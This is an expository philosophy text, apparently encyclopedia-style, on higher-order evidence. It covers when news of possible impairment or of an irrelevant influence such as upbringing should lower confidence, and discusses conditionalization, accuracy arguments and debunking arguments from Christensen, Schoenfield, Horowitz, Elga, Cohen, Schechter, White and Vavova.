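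Steglich-Petersen thinks doubts about your own reasoning can reduce resilience in the same way. His example is Bob, a juror in a hit-and-run case involving a taxi. In the town, 5% of taxis are blue and the rest are green. A witness who identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time says that the taxi was blue. Bob correctly calculates that the probability it was blue is 0.17. But he has always found probability hard, and he wouldn't be surprised to be far off. His doubt isn't evidence that 0.17 is too high or that it is too low, so he has no reason to move in either direction. Steglich-Petersen concludes that Bob may stay at 0.17 but should hold that credence less firmly than Bill, a fellow juror who is good at probability and got the same answer.

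This is plausible when the new evidence is someone else's opinion. If a third juror reads the same evidence as supporting 0.5, Bob should move further towards that figure than Bill. It is harder to accept Steglich-Petersen's claim that Bob should also move further than Bill if the prosecutor produces a trace of blue paint from the scene. By the formula above, two jurors who both start at 0.17 and agree about how strongly the paint points to a blue taxi should end up with the same credence. Steglich-Petersen argues that Bob should lean towards his reading of the paint because he trusts it more than his reading of the earlier evidence, just as he would lean towards the more reliable of two advisers. But Steglich-Petersen still has to explain why Bob's doubts should affect his credence after the paint turns up when they didn't before.

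Steglich-Petersen combines the proposal with a theory on which believing something outright requires a high and stable credence. In an example he takes from Allen Coates, Watson correctly concludes that the butler is guilty, and Holmes tells him only that his conclusion is irrational. Holmes sometimes says this even about conclusions he accepts, because he is judging Watson's reasoning, so his remark gives Watson no reason to think the butler innocent. Steglich-Petersen thinks Watson can keep his high credence but should hold it so loosely that it is no longer stable enough to count as a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups this proposal with work by Leah Henderson, as a view on which higher-order evidence matters without requiring people to suspend judgment.

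Steglich-Petersen accepts that credence itself must change when the news indicates which way you have probably erred, as it does for the primed juror. The same applies to Aisha, although hypoxia doesn't favour either answer. Her readings make it either 99% likely that she has enough fuel or 99% likely that she doesn't, so if her credence of 0.99 is mistaken, it is far too high. Steglich-Petersen also says that a person may keep a credence she doubts as long as she thinks it more likely to be correct than any other, but Aisha has no reason to think 0.99 more likely to be correct than 0.01. Lower resilience may be the right response to vague worries about middling credences like Bob's, but for Aisha it can't replace a fall in confidence.

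### Doubt about all your reasoning

To correct for a suspected fault in your thinking, you have to reason about it. Aisha can do this if hypoxia disrupts long calculations but leaves simple thoughts mostly intact, because "half the pilots up here get this wrong" is a simple thought. Christensen asks what happens when you also doubt the reasoning you would use to make the correction.

Hui volunteers to test a stronger version of Alicia's drug, which ruins both her logic and her ability to allow for the effects of drugs. She hears the facts about the birthdays, and it seems to her that the conclusion follows. She could go with that first impression because she can't trust herself to correct it, but doing so in earlier trials often left her confident of falsehoods. She could instead ignore both the facts and the drug. Either way, she would be adjusting her beliefs to allow for the drug, which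 she has reason to think she does badly. Christensen has no clear idea what a perfectly rational person in her position would believe, and he doubts that we should expect Independence to supply an answer. The instrument formula requires estimates of p, a and b, and Hui has reason to distrust any estimate she comes up with.

Someone who had reason to doubt all her thinking at once would also have reason to doubt the conclusion that she should be sceptical about everything, because she would reach that conclusion by thinking. Some philosophers conclude that such total defeat is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is hard to reconcile with the fact that defeat comes in degrees, since it doesn't explain the cases just short of total doubt. Christensen finds it plausible that people have a default entitlement to trust their own thinking, because nobody could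 rationally base a belief on a source without being able to trust it. This explains how someone with no evidence about her reliability can start trusting her thinking, but Hui has plenty of such evidence, so it doesn't settle what she should do.

Less extreme versions of the problem are common. Christensen describes Isaac, who thinks that his country's president is a habitual liar. Isaac loathes the president and knows that this may distort his judgment. When he estimates how badly, the same loathing is likely to make him too generous to himself and too hard on compatriots who disagree with him. So he should be less confident than his estimate of his reliability suggests. Christensen thinks this is clear, but he doesn't know how to calculate the further reduction, or whether the reasons for doubt ever come to an end.

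Irena may be in the same position. The staff at her school publicly shamed doubters, which could have left her reluctant to take doubts about the school's teaching seriously. If so, when she reads the training manual, she should suspect that she is underestimating how far it should lower her confidence.

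## Is lowering confidence compatible with the standard rules of probability?

Bayesian epistemology treats credences as probabilities and has a rule for changing them when you learn something. When applied to Aisha's case, the rule appears to leave her credence at 0.99. So anyone who thinks she should drop to 0.5 has to explain what is wrong with the rule or with this way of applying it.

### Conditionalization

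The rule is conditionalization. When you learn some evidence E, your new credence in a claim H should equal the credence you already had in H on the supposition that E is true:

new Cr(H) = Cr(H | E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E)

Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, illustrates it with the example of buying a pet for her son from a shop that has a green lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander. Suppose you think she is equally likely to buy each one, and then learn that she bought a salamander. Your credence was 1/3 that she would buy the red salamander and 2/3 that she would buy a salamander, so your credence in the red one should now be 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 1/2.

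Now suppose that, the day before her flight, Aisha considers how likely she is to have enough fuel if her instruments give certain readings. By stipulation, the probability is 0.99. It is still 0.99 if they give those readings and she is short of oxygen at the time, because a lack of oxygen in her brain doesn't use up fuel. If she then learns both things in the air, conditionalization requires her to be 0.99 confident that she has enough fuel.

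The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that there are exceptions. If you are studying whether people often make mistakes with statistical data, the news that you made one is a data point. But in the puzzling cases, the news has no such direct bearing on the claim, and Schwarz finds it hard to see how it could bear on the claim indirectly.

### Sunday and Monday

Christensen uses an example to show that the rule and the defeat view can require different levels of confidence. A scientist will get an experimental result on Monday. One possible result, E, would be very surprising unless her hypothesis H were true. On Sunday she is unsure of H, but highly confident of it on the supposition that she will find E. If she finds E on Monday, she should become highly confident of H, as conditionalization requires.

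Suppose she might also learn on Monday that someone drugged her breakfast coffee with something that ruins people's judgment of explanations. On Sunday she should think that H is very likely if she gets E, whether or not anyone drugs her, because the drug has nothing to do with what she is studying. But if she learns on Monday that she got E and was drugged, Christensen thinks she should not be confident of H, even if the drug hasn't affected her. So her credence in H after learning these facts should be lower than her Sunday credence in H on the supposition that they are true.

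Perhaps she could close the gap by remembering what she thought on Sunday, when nobody had drugged her. In response, Christensen stipulates that the drug also distorts people's memories of their earlier credences. Evidence that it may have distorted hers is enough to stop her from relying on them, even if it didn't. But if she had written down her Sunday verdict and could trust the note, she could presumably be confident of H.

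No mismatch arises when the problem is with her equipment. Suppose E is an instrument reading, and she might learn on Monday that a power surge that morning left the instrument miscalibrated. On Sunday, she is not confident of H if she supposes that she will get this reading from a miscalibrated instrument. If she learns on Monday that this has happened, she should not be confident of H then either.

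### Does it matter that she knows what day it is?

The scientist also learns on Monday that it is Monday. On Sunday she could think of being drugged on Monday as a future misfortune, but on Monday it means that something may be wrong with her current thinking. Her new evidence therefore includes more than the result and the drug, so conditionalization doesn't strictly require her Monday credence to match her Sunday credence conditional on those two facts.

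Christensen accepts this and no longer treats the example as a counterexample to conditionalization. He still thinks it reveals a difference between the two kinds of evidence. In the power surge case, the surge also happens at Monday's breakfast and the scientist also learns what day it is, but the date plays no important part.

Schoenfield asks whether defenders of the defeat view could build on the point about dates. She describes an encyclopedia that records everything that ever happens but has no "you are here" sticker. Aisha could learn from it that a pilot of her name is hypoxic on a certain Monday, but not that she is that pilot or that today is that Monday. Philosophers call the missing information self-locating. It can clearly affect what you should do. If you learn that a shopper is trailing sugar from his cart, you needn't do anything until you realize that the shopper is you.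 Perhaps "I am impaired now" affects what you should believe in the same way. Aisha could then have a credence of 0.5 that she has enough fuel, conditional on her instruments giving these readings and her being impaired *now*. When she learned this on Monday, conditionalization would bring her credence to 0.5.

Schoenfield argues that this misapplies the rule. Suppose that on a Sunday you think a café is fairly likely to open on national holidays if it is open today. On Monday you learn that it is "open today". You should now use the credence you had on the supposition that you would learn this on Monday. You shouldn't use your Sunday opinion about what "open today" would show, because opening on a Monday isn't evidence about whether the café opens on holidays.

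So Aisha should ask on Sunday how likely she is to have enough fuel, supposing that on Monday she learns these readings and "I am impaired now". This is the same as supposing that she gets the readings and is impaired on Monday, and the answer is again 0.99. Schoenfield allows that conditionalizing on self-locating information is sometimes right, as when you form the supposition and learn the fact on the same day, but Aisha forms the supposition on Sunday and learns the fact on Monday.

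### Which credence should you expect to be more accurate?

There is also an argument for conditionalization based on accuracy. A credence in a claim is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if it is false. A common measure of inaccuracy is squared error, which for a credence of c is (1 − c)² if the claim is true and c² if it is false. Your expected error is the average of these two values, weighted by how likely the claim is to be true or false.

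Suppose your evidence supports a claim to degree 0.9. If you are 0.9 confident of it, your expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If you suspend judgment at 0.5, your error is 0.25 whether or not the claim is true. Certainty would also be worse than 0.9, with an expected error of 0.10. Squared error is one of the strictly proper measures of error, which means that every credence has a lower expected error than any alternative when that credence is used to calculate the expectation.

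Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that, on any such measure, conditionalizing has the greatest expected accuracy of any way of responding to evidence. As Schoenfield explains, the proof applies to people who are certain that exactly one of the things they might learn is true, and that they will learn only truths. Judged on Sunday, Aisha's expected error in the original case is about 0.01 if she ends up 0.99 confident of what her readings support, and 0.25 if she ends up 0.5 confident. So the defeat view requires her to adopt a credence that she expects in advance to be much less accurate than another she could have.

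Schoenfield considers and rejects several reasons for thinking that this comparison is unfair to the defeat view. One is that believing every truth and no falsehood would be even more accurate, yet nobody thinks rationality requires it. But following that rule would require information Aisha doesn't have, whereas she has the readings and only has to respond to them. Another is that an impaired pilot can't respond correctly to the readings, but Aisha may not be impaired.

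Perhaps rationality can't require a response from someone who has no reason to expect she will get it right. Schoenfield replies with the example of a sports fan who knows that he is overconfident about his team half the time, through wishful thinking, and underconfident the other half, through fear of disappointment. He can't expect to arrive at the credence his evidence supports, but his wishful beliefs are still irrational.

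A defender of the defeat view might also ask why Aisha should care on Monday about what looked best on Sunday. If her credence on Monday is 0.5, then 0.5 has the lowest expected error by her own current estimate. That is true, but it doesn't help show that her credence should be 0.5, because if she had stayed at 0.99, then 0.99 would have had the lowest expected error by her estimate.

### Plans to follow and plans to make

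Schoenfield thinks the accuracy argument goes wrong because it covers only cases where you succeed in doing what you planned. A holiday on the moon would be more exciting than a camping trip. But if you plan to go to the moon, you will probably spend your holiday moping at home, whereas if you plan to go camping, you will probably go. So camping is the better plan to make, even though the moon trip would be the better plan to follow.

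The same can be true of plans about what to believe. Suppose again that your evidence supports a claim to degree 0.9, but an impairment makes you read the evidence backwards half the time. You plan to be 0.9 confident of whatever the evidence supports. When you read it correctly, your expected error is 0.09. When you read it backwards, you are only 0.1 confident of a claim that is 90% likely to be true, and your expected error is 0.9 × 0.9² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.73. The average is 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 you would get by planning to suspend judgment.

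| Credence you plan to have in what the evidence supports | Expected error if you read it correctly | Expected error if you read it backwards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The 0.7 row represents the kind of compromise Thomas Kelly's total evidence view might suggest, and it also does worse than suspending judgment. Schoenfield proves that this holds for every strictly proper measure. More generally, she shows that if your conclusions on a question are right with probability r, the best plan is to have credence r in whatever you conclude. If you read the evidence in this example backwards only a quarter of the time, your conclusions would be right 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and you should plan to be 0.7 confident of them. This justifies calibration without treating it as a basic principle.

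The argument assumes that hypoxia spoils calculations but not the ability to suspend judgment. It also depends on what people would do if they planned to stay steadfast. Schoenfield notes that such a person might realize she can't tell what her evidence supports, and so keep her confidence at 0.5. The two plans would then lead to the same result, and planning to be steadfast would still have no advantage.

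Showing that a plan is good also doesn't establish that a belief is rational. The usual accuracy argument has a similar gap. *Best Laid Plans* points out that it needs a further principle, which Schoenfield calls Best-Plan-to-Follow, under which the rational plan is the one with the greatest expected accuracy for someone who succeeds in following it. Schoenfield had already argued in *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* (2015) that people who hold certain common views about higher-order evidence can't accept this picture. Someone on the steadfast side can reply, in the spirit of Lasonen-Aarnio, that her alternative merely identifies a sensible policy for pilots.

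### Are plans the right thing to assess?

Horowitz argues that we shouldn't use plans to justify rules of belief, because the best plan can be plainly irrational. In another version of her example about a pet, the buyer wants you to be right and can make her choice match your belief. If you believe that she will buy the red salamander, she buys it, and if you have no opinion, she tosses a coin between the red one and the spotted one. You then learn that her pet is a salamander. It seems rational to be 50% confident that it is red, with an error of 0.25. But if you had planned to become certain that it was red, you would have been right, with an error of zero. So the most accurate plan is to become certain of something for which you have no evidence.

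This is a problem for both of Schoenfield's ways of assessing plans, since becoming certain that the salamander is red seems no harder than suspending judgment. The example undermines the general claim that a belief is rational if it results from the plan with the greatest expected accuracy, and Schoenfield's argument seems to need some such claim. It doesn't undermine the figures in the table, because Aisha's beliefs can't affect her fuel.

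Horowitz has another objection that bears more directly on self-doubt. If you assess a plan for responding rationally to your evidence by imagining that you carry it out, then your response is rational in the situation you imagine. You would therefore never have to allow for evidence, however strong, that it isn't rational. She adds that assessing plans by what happens when people try to follow them, as Schoenfield proposes, doesn't justify conditionalization either, since a rule such as "suspend judgment about any calculation you do at this altitude" does better by that standard.

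Horowitz prefers to defend conditionalization as a good disposition to have. She compares Connie and Donnie, who both think Horowitz's pet is almost certainly green if it is a lizard. When they learn that it is a lizard, Connie becomes confident it is green, and Donnie becomes confident it is blue. Given what he has learned, Donnie's new belief is inaccurate by his own lights.

This explains the appeal of conditionalization without assuming that anyone planned to follow it. It also seems to pose a problem for the defeat view, although Horowitz doesn't take a side on the pilot case in this paper. On Sunday, Aisha thinks that a credence of 0.5 would be far too low if she got these readings at this altitude, so if she drops to 0.5 when that happens, she resembles Donnie.

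### Predictably misleading evidence

Evidence can mislead people, but they usually can't tell in advance that it will. If you knew that your evidence was going to support a particular falsehood, you could refuse to follow it. But in *Predictably Misleading Evidence* (2019), Horowitz argues that people can tell in advance that higher-order evidence will mislead them.

We can put her point in terms of squared error. Suppose that Aisha's readings will support having enough fuel to degree 0.9, and that there is a 50% chance she will also learn that she may be hypoxic. If she believes what the readings support in either case, her expected error is 0.09. If she correctly follows the defeat view, her credence will be 0.9 without a warning and 0.5 with one, so her expected error is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.17. So, judged on Sunday, Aisha can expect to be more accurate if she believes what the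 readings alone support than if she believes what all her evidence supports.

A warning about an instrument is different, because learning more about whether the instrument works makes you more accurate on average. Suppose a fuel gauge reads "enough", and the chance that there is enough fuel is 90% if the gauge works and 50% if it doesn't. If there is an even chance that the gauge is broken, your credence should be 0.7 and your expected error is 0.21. If you will find out whether it is broken before settling on a credence, your credence will be 0.9 or 0.5, and your expected error falls to 0.17.

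The figures for Aisha are based on the assumption that she will read her instruments correctly. They show that the defeat view can't explain the value of a warning by what it adds to a perfect reading of the evidence. Real pilots may misread their instruments, so the figures don't show that they would be better off without warnings.

A defender of the defeat view might treat Aisha's reasoning like the gauge, but would then have to say that the readings alone never justified 0.9 confidence that she had enough fuel. If the comparison holds and she knows in the air that there is an even chance she is impaired, she should be 0.7 confident before she finds out whether she is, and finding out should improve her expected accuracy. But on Sunday, supposing she got these readings, she was 0.9 confident of having enough fuel whether or not she was impaired.

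### Treating your reasoning as an instrument

Schoenfield investigates this strategy in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (2025). It is attractive because conditionalization works well for ordinary instruments. If you learn that an instrument is no better than chance, conditionalization returns you to the credence you had before you read it, because that was already your credence conditional on a useless instrument giving this reading.

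In her version of the pilot case, the pilot is 0.5 confident that she has enough fuel before she looks at her instruments. Treating her reasoning as an instrument, we could describe her as follows:

1. Before she reasons, she has some credence that the readings support having enough fuel.
2. She reasons, and her reasoning comes out as "the readings support it".
3. She conditionalizes on the fact that it came out this way, so her credence that they support it rises.
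4. She learns about the hypoxia, so that credence returns to its starting point.

Defenders of the defeat view think she should end up 0.5 confident that she has enough fuel, because she is 0.5 confident that her readings support this. Her confidence in step 1 must therefore also have been 0.5, which seems natural for someone who hasn't done the calculation yet.

The trouble comes from the link between the pilot's two credences. Schoenfield uses a version of Elga's New Rational Reflection, on which the pilot's credence about the fuel should match her best estimate of what a fully informed rational credence would be. Suppose the readings support having enough fuel either to degree 0.9 or to degree 0.1, and the pilot is 0.5 confident of each. Her credence in having enough fuel, given the readings alone, should then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. But if that is the rational credence given the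 readings, they support neither answer, which contradicts the stipulation that they strongly support one.

One could give up that stipulation. The readings alone would then leave the pilot's credence at 0.5, but the readings together with the fact that she judged them favourable would support a high credence. When she learned of the hypoxia, her judgment would no longer provide that support, and her credence would return to 0.5. She would conditionalize throughout, and none of her evidence would be predictably misleading.

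Schoenfield argues that this version undermines itself. The pilot is supposed to judge that the readings support having enough fuel. But if she accepts the theory, she knows that the readings alone support neither answer, so she can't sincerely make that judgment. Her initial credence that the readings support having enough fuel should also be close to zero, not 0.5. The strategy fails because it uses the notion of rationality twice, once to define what her reasoning is meant to measure and once to set the standards for how she should use the result.

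People who reject the comparison with instruments face a problem too. Bayesians often imagine an ideal thinker who has worked out what every possible body of evidence would support before she encounters it. If the pilot were like that, her view of the readings wouldn't depend on anything her brain did at high altitude. It would then be unclear why hypoxia should make her doubt that view, or why her credence that the readings support having enough fuel should fall to 0.5, since it was never 0.5 before.

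### Two kinds of credence

Schoenfield proposes to keep the comparison with instruments but change what the instrument measures. She observes that the question "What is your credence?" can be vague. Suppose someone asked her, before a flight, how likely she would be to have enough fuel given certain readings. If she had no answer within five seconds, we could naturally call her agnostic. But if careful thought would make her confident, we could also naturally say that she was already disposed to think it likely. She calls the first her instantaneous credence and the second her reflective credence.

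Before the flight, the pilot's instantaneous credence that she has enough fuel, given the readings, is 0.5, and her reflective credence is high. In the air, she works through the readings and learns her reflective credence. She normally treats her reflective opinions as an expert's, so her instantaneous credence rises. When she hears about the hypoxia, she stops treating the opinions she reaches on this flight as an expert's, and her instantaneous credence returns to 0.5.

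She updates her instantaneous credences by conditionalization at each step. The earlier contradiction doesn't arise, because she is unsure about a psychological fact, namely what she would think on reflection, and not about what it is rational to think.

The pilot's reflective credences don't change by conditionalization. Before the flight, she would have said on reflection that these readings made it likely she had enough fuel, even if she were hypoxic when she judged them. On the plane, no amount of reflection will convince her that she has enough. To explain this, Schoenfield invents "paper credences", the opinions you would have if you read every piece of paper within reach. If a newspaper on your table predicts rain, your paper credence in rain is high even if you haven't read it. When someone moves the newspaper away, your paper credence changes although you have learned nothing about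 the weather. Similarly, the pilot could have gained information by reasoning clearly on the ground, but she can't get it at high altitude.

Schoenfield presents this as a sketch of what people are doing when they give up a belief in response to such news, not as a theory of ideal rationality. As a description, it fits the scientist on Monday well. A note of her Sunday verdict would help her because it would let her recover what she thought with a clear head. But Schoenfield's account leaves open which of the two credences a rational person should act on or count as her opinion. A defender of the steadfast view could say that rationality concerns what someone's evidence supports, and that the pilot's reflective credence before the flight was the correct one.

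### What has to give way?

Defenders of the steadfast view can argue from this conflict that the defeat view is wrong, because conditionalization works well elsewhere and gives their answer in these cases. But the standard rules of probability also require certainty about every truth of logic, so under those rules a student is irrational if she is unsure of a sum she hasn't worked out yet. If we don't think she is irrational, then breaking the rules isn't enough to show that Aisha would be.

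Philosophers may also have misdescribed the cases. The proposals about self-locating information and about instruments both try to keep the rules by redescribing what Aisha learns or is unsure of. Ben Levinstein suggests that she loses information, as people do when they forget, and conditionalization isn't meant to cover forgetting. Schoenfield doubts this because she can't identify any suitable information that the pilot has lost. The pilot still knows what her instruments read, and she was never certain of what the readings supported. She may no longer know what her earlier credences were, but Schoenfield doubts that people need to know this to update rationally. Schoenfield's own proposal avoids the difficulty, but it gives up the idea that the pilot's confidence falls because she doubts that her belief is rational.

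The third option is to restrict the rules to thinkers who have no reason to doubt that they can follow them. Bayesians already make allowances for people who forget things or haven't worked out all the logical consequences of what they know. The restriction would have to exclude even some perfect thinkers, because Christensen's perfect reasoner can get evidence that someone has drugged her.

The accuracy results support a restriction of this kind. Greaves and Wallace's proof shows that conditionalizing is best for someone who succeeds at it, and the table shows that someone who often fails can do worse by trying to conditionalize than by suspending judgment. Aisha has been told that she is as likely to fail as to succeed, so the proof doesn't settle what she should believe. But we would need a further argument to show that she is irrational if she tries and succeeds.

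## Does it matter whether the influence changed your standards of reasoning?

Aisha fears that she has miscalculated, but has no doubts about how to calculate. Someone else might follow their own rules of reasoning perfectly and then learn that they would have had different rules if they had gone to another school. It is less clear what this person has to worry about, since the news doesn't suggest that they made a mistake by their own standards.

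### Twins and graduate students

In *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000), G. A. Cohen starts from his own communist upbringing and then imagines identical twins raised apart, one of whom becomes a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. When they meet at twenty, neither persuades the other, because each has learned how to answer the other's arguments. Then they realize that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped religions. Cohen thinks this realization should make it harder for both to keep their convictions.

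He allows that the twins have reasons for their beliefs, and that each may have examined hers carefully and found them good. But if their reasons are equally good, only their upbringing explains why they disagree. Someone who believes that the earth is round can admit that he would have thought it flat if he had grown up among flat-earthers, but he is in a better position than the twins because he has overwhelming evidence that it is round.

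Cohen sets out the problem as an argument:

1. It isn't rational to believe a claim rather than its rival if you know that you lack good reason to prefer it.
2. You lack good reason to prefer it if you can't justifiably think that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival.
3. Many people who believe what they grew up believing can easily come to see that their upbringing, and not better grounds, explains why they hold that belief rather than its rival.
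4. So their beliefs are irrational.

Cohen isn't sure whether the argument is sound. We don't usually consider such people irrational, but he finds it hard to say which premise is false.

The problem also affects abstract theory, so giving up religious and political convictions wouldn't solve it. In 1961, Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to distinguish analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", which are true because of what the words mean, from synthetic truths, which depend on something more. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. O. Quine, had argued that there are no analytic truths. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and rejected them. Most philosophers of his generation who studied at Harvard rejected the distinction, and Cohen can't believe this was a coincidence.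 Oxford may have given him a deeper case for the distinction than outsiders heard, but Harvard presumably gave its students an equally deep case against it.

### Did you break your own rules?

Elga thinks Cohen's response should depend on how Oxford influenced him. He uses "standards" to mean a person's beliefs about which ways of reasoning are good or bad. He compares two versions of the story.

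In the first version, both universities teach the same standards, but students are not critical enough of arguments from the local experts. Cohen should then become much less confident because, like a pilot at risk of hypoxia, he has evidence that he reasoned in a way he himself considers bad.

In the second version, the universities teach different standards and their students apply them perfectly. Elga thinks Cohen has no special reason to become less confident, because nothing he has learned suggests that he failed to follow his own standards. He can consider himself lucky to have gone to Oxford.

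The same goes for Elga's twins, Jack and Jill, who grew up together with the same evidence. Jill believes in God and Jack doesn't. Their parents confess that they gave one baby a "theist treatment", which makes arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive, and the other an "atheist treatment", which does the opposite. They tossed a coin to decide which twin got which. On Elga's view, both twins should lose confidence if the treatments made them misjudge arguments by their own standards. If the treatments gave them different standards, which they then applied correctly, neither needs to lose confidence.

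Elga admits that it is still unsettling to learn that chance gave you your standards. He traces the feeling to this argument:

1. At most one university's view of the distinction is justified, so Cohen had at least a 50% chance of ending up with an unjustified view.
2. He has no independent reason to think that he was lucky.
3. So it would be unreasonable for him to be confident that he was lucky.

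Elga compares Cohen's argument with a general argument for scepticism. Some sets of beliefs are perfectly coherent but unjustified. You have no independent reason to think that yours isn't one of them, so you shouldn't be confident that it isn't. Both arguments rely on inferring that confidence is unreasonable from the lack of an independent reason for it. Elga doesn't say how to block that inference, but he thinks that whatever blocks it in the sceptical argument will also block it in Cohen's. If he's right, learning about Oxford's influence draws your attention to an old sceptical worry but doesn't strengthen it.

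An obvious objection is that "I was lucky" is sometimes a terrible answer. If you learned that someone had tossed a coin to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, you couldn't just conclude that you had escaped. Elga agrees, but he thinks perception differs from your overall judgment about what to believe. You can step back from how things look and correct for a distortion, as drivers do when a side mirror carries a warning about distances. Your overall judgment already takes such corrections into account, so at some point you have to stand by it.

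He supports this with the case of Jill, who could easily learn that a coin toss had determined how she makes judgments if her parents showed her the drugs, a video of the toss and an old newspaper report about it. Yet if nobody could reasonably stand by their own judgments while thinking that this had happened to them, no reasonable person could ever learn that it had.

One could reply that Jill might accept the evidence and become agnostic about God. Elga blocks this reply by stipulating that the treatments also affect what the twins think after hearing about them, so even an agnostic Jill would owe her agnosticism partly to the coin. His argument then shows that a reasonable person can hold *some* opinion that she traces to chance, but not that Jill can reasonably remain a confident believer.

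Another way to defend Cohen is permissivism, the view that people can sometimes respond to the same evidence in different but equally rational ways. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that some worries about irrelevant influences disappear if this is true. If the Oxford and Harvard views are both rational, Cohen can't infer from Oxford's influence that his own view is irrational. On DiPaolo and Simpson's reading, she also requires that a person's standards seem to that person at least as likely to lead to the truth as any alternative. Vavova points out that the influence could still be evidence that the belief is false, because two equally rational people who contradict each other can't both be right. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that appealing to standards doesn't remove the arbitrariness of choosing one permitted response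 over another.

### Can you put your reliability down to luck?

Schechter replies that Elga overlooks the possibility that your standards might require you to become less confident when you learn where they came from. In that case, you hadn't violated your standards before you learned this, but you would violate them by ignoring it.

Schechter thinks some of our actual standards are like this, because we prefer theories that explain striking facts to theories that treat them as accidents. Being reliable about a whole subject is striking. If a coin toss determined how you think about the subject, your reliability would be a coincidence. You could doubt that it was a coincidence, decide that your reliability isn't so striking, or doubt that you are reliable. He thinks there will often be some pressure to do all three. You should therefore usually lose some confidence in your reliability, and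 in the beliefs that depend on it.

Schechter tests Elga's diagnosis with two stories. Suppose you think that only one of the many coherent sets of standards for some subject is correct. In one story, you believe that God gave you the correct set because he wants people to know the truth. In the other, you believe that he chose your set by tossing a coin many times. In both stories, you know about the coherent alternatives and have no independent reason to trust your own standards. If those facts fully explained the unease, the stories should be equally unsettling. Schechter finds the coin tosses much more unsettling, because they leave you with no explanation of how your standards came to be correct.

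Elga's view would also defeat some well-known philosophical arguments. Mathematical Platonists believe that numbers exist outside space and time and don't cause anything. Their critics object that this leaves no way to explain how mathematicians come to have mostly true beliefs about numbers. If Elga is right, Platonists can attribute this success to luck, provided that mathematicians follow their own standards. Moral realists, who believe in moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, could say the same to critics who trace moral beliefs to evolution. Schechter thinks we should be slow to dismiss all such arguments at once, though he doesn't treat this as a refutation of Elga.

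Elga could accept much of Schechter's reply. He already thinks people should correct for violations of their own standards, and if Cohen's standards favour explanations over coincidences, Cohen would violate them by ignoring what he has learned about Oxford. Elga and Schechter would still disagree about how often people's standards make the origin of a belief relevant.

Schechter's account is less helpful against a skilful manipulator, because it only requires the explanation of your reliability to be good from your own point of view. A political movement could teach its pupils that hardship lets people see history clearly, and that the school's harsh regime gave them this ability. Pupils who believed this could explain their reliability as easily as someone who believes in a truth-loving God.

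Schechter also allows for a possible exception. Elga used a comparison with consumer magazines to argue that a person's most basic methods of forming beliefs can't consistently require her to distrust them. If Elga is right, someone who learned that she had those methods by accident couldn't respond by doubting them. Schechter finds the consequences of such arguments hard to believe but doesn't know how to refute the arguments.

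### Is disagreement the real worry?

In *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), Roger White examines remarks such as "you just believe that because you went to Oxford". He distinguishes two ways in which an explanation can debunk a belief: blocking, where it shows that the belief was never justified, and undermining, where it removes justification that the person had until she heard it. If you learn that a hypnotist gave you your belief about the capital of Maine, you discover that you never had good grounds for it. If you read Vavova's pet-therapy data correctly, the experimenters' email can at most undermine your belief, because it was justified until then.

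Higher-order defeat occurs only when evidence undermines a justification you already had, which matters for people whose standards were altered. If following bad standards faultlessly can't justify a belief, someone whose school gave her bad standards never had a justification to lose. Elga leaves open whether living up to your own standards is enough to justify a belief. He claims only that learning where the standards came from gives you no further reason for doubt.

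White also rejects the general test that a belief is suspect if you would have held it even if it had been false. Suppose you sent a parcel yesterday with an excellent courier and believe that it has arrived. If it had gone missing this morning, nobody would have told you yet, so you would still believe that it had arrived. But your belief may be perfectly reasonable. The test can also miss bad beliefs. If a hypnotist makes you believe that 7 × 13 = 91, we can't ask what you would have believed if that had been false, because it couldn't have been false.

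White suspects that much of the unease in Cohen's case comes from disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be bothered that clever and well-informed philosophers reject the distinction, rather than that Oxford influenced him. As Vavova reports, White considers a variant in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it had would reject the distinction. White grants that this would undermine Cohen's belief. But the best explanations he can find for why it would, such as that Harvard's professors can argue well for their views, seem to depend on disagreement too.

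Vavova objects that people could always have disagreed with us, so White would need to explain why these merely possible students matter when others don't. She also thinks he confuses correlation with cause, since disagreement may accompany every troubling influence without being what makes it troubling. If a dictator brainwashed everyone in the same way, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out would have good reason to worry. Andreas Mogensen defends a view like White's by arguing that disagreement still counts when only arbitrary reasons prevent it, and he could say this about the dictator's subjects. But their missing disagreement seems to matter because the dictator damaged their judgment, which supports Vavova.

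### Reason to doubt yourself, or no reason to trust yourself?

Vavova thinks White and Elga both fear scepticism because the principle they consider is too demanding, and she distinguishes it from a more modest one. Both principles use "independent" roughly as Independence does, to describe reasons that don't rely on the belief in question or the case for it.

- **The Good Independent Reason Principle:** you must revise your confidence in a claim, as far as you can, to the degree that independent considerations give you good reason to think you are mistaken about it.
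- **The No Independent Reason Principle:** you must revise your confidence in a claim, as far as you can, to the degree that independent considerations fail to give you good reason to think you are *not* mistaken about such matters.

The No Independent Reason Principle threatens nearly everything you believe. Philosophers design sceptical scenarios to cast doubt on everything you could appeal to. If all your experiences might come from a machine, you have no independent reason to think that they don't, so the principle would require you to give up your beliefs about the world. The Good Independent Reason Principle doesn't have this result, because the mere possibility of a machine is no reason to think that you are connected to one.

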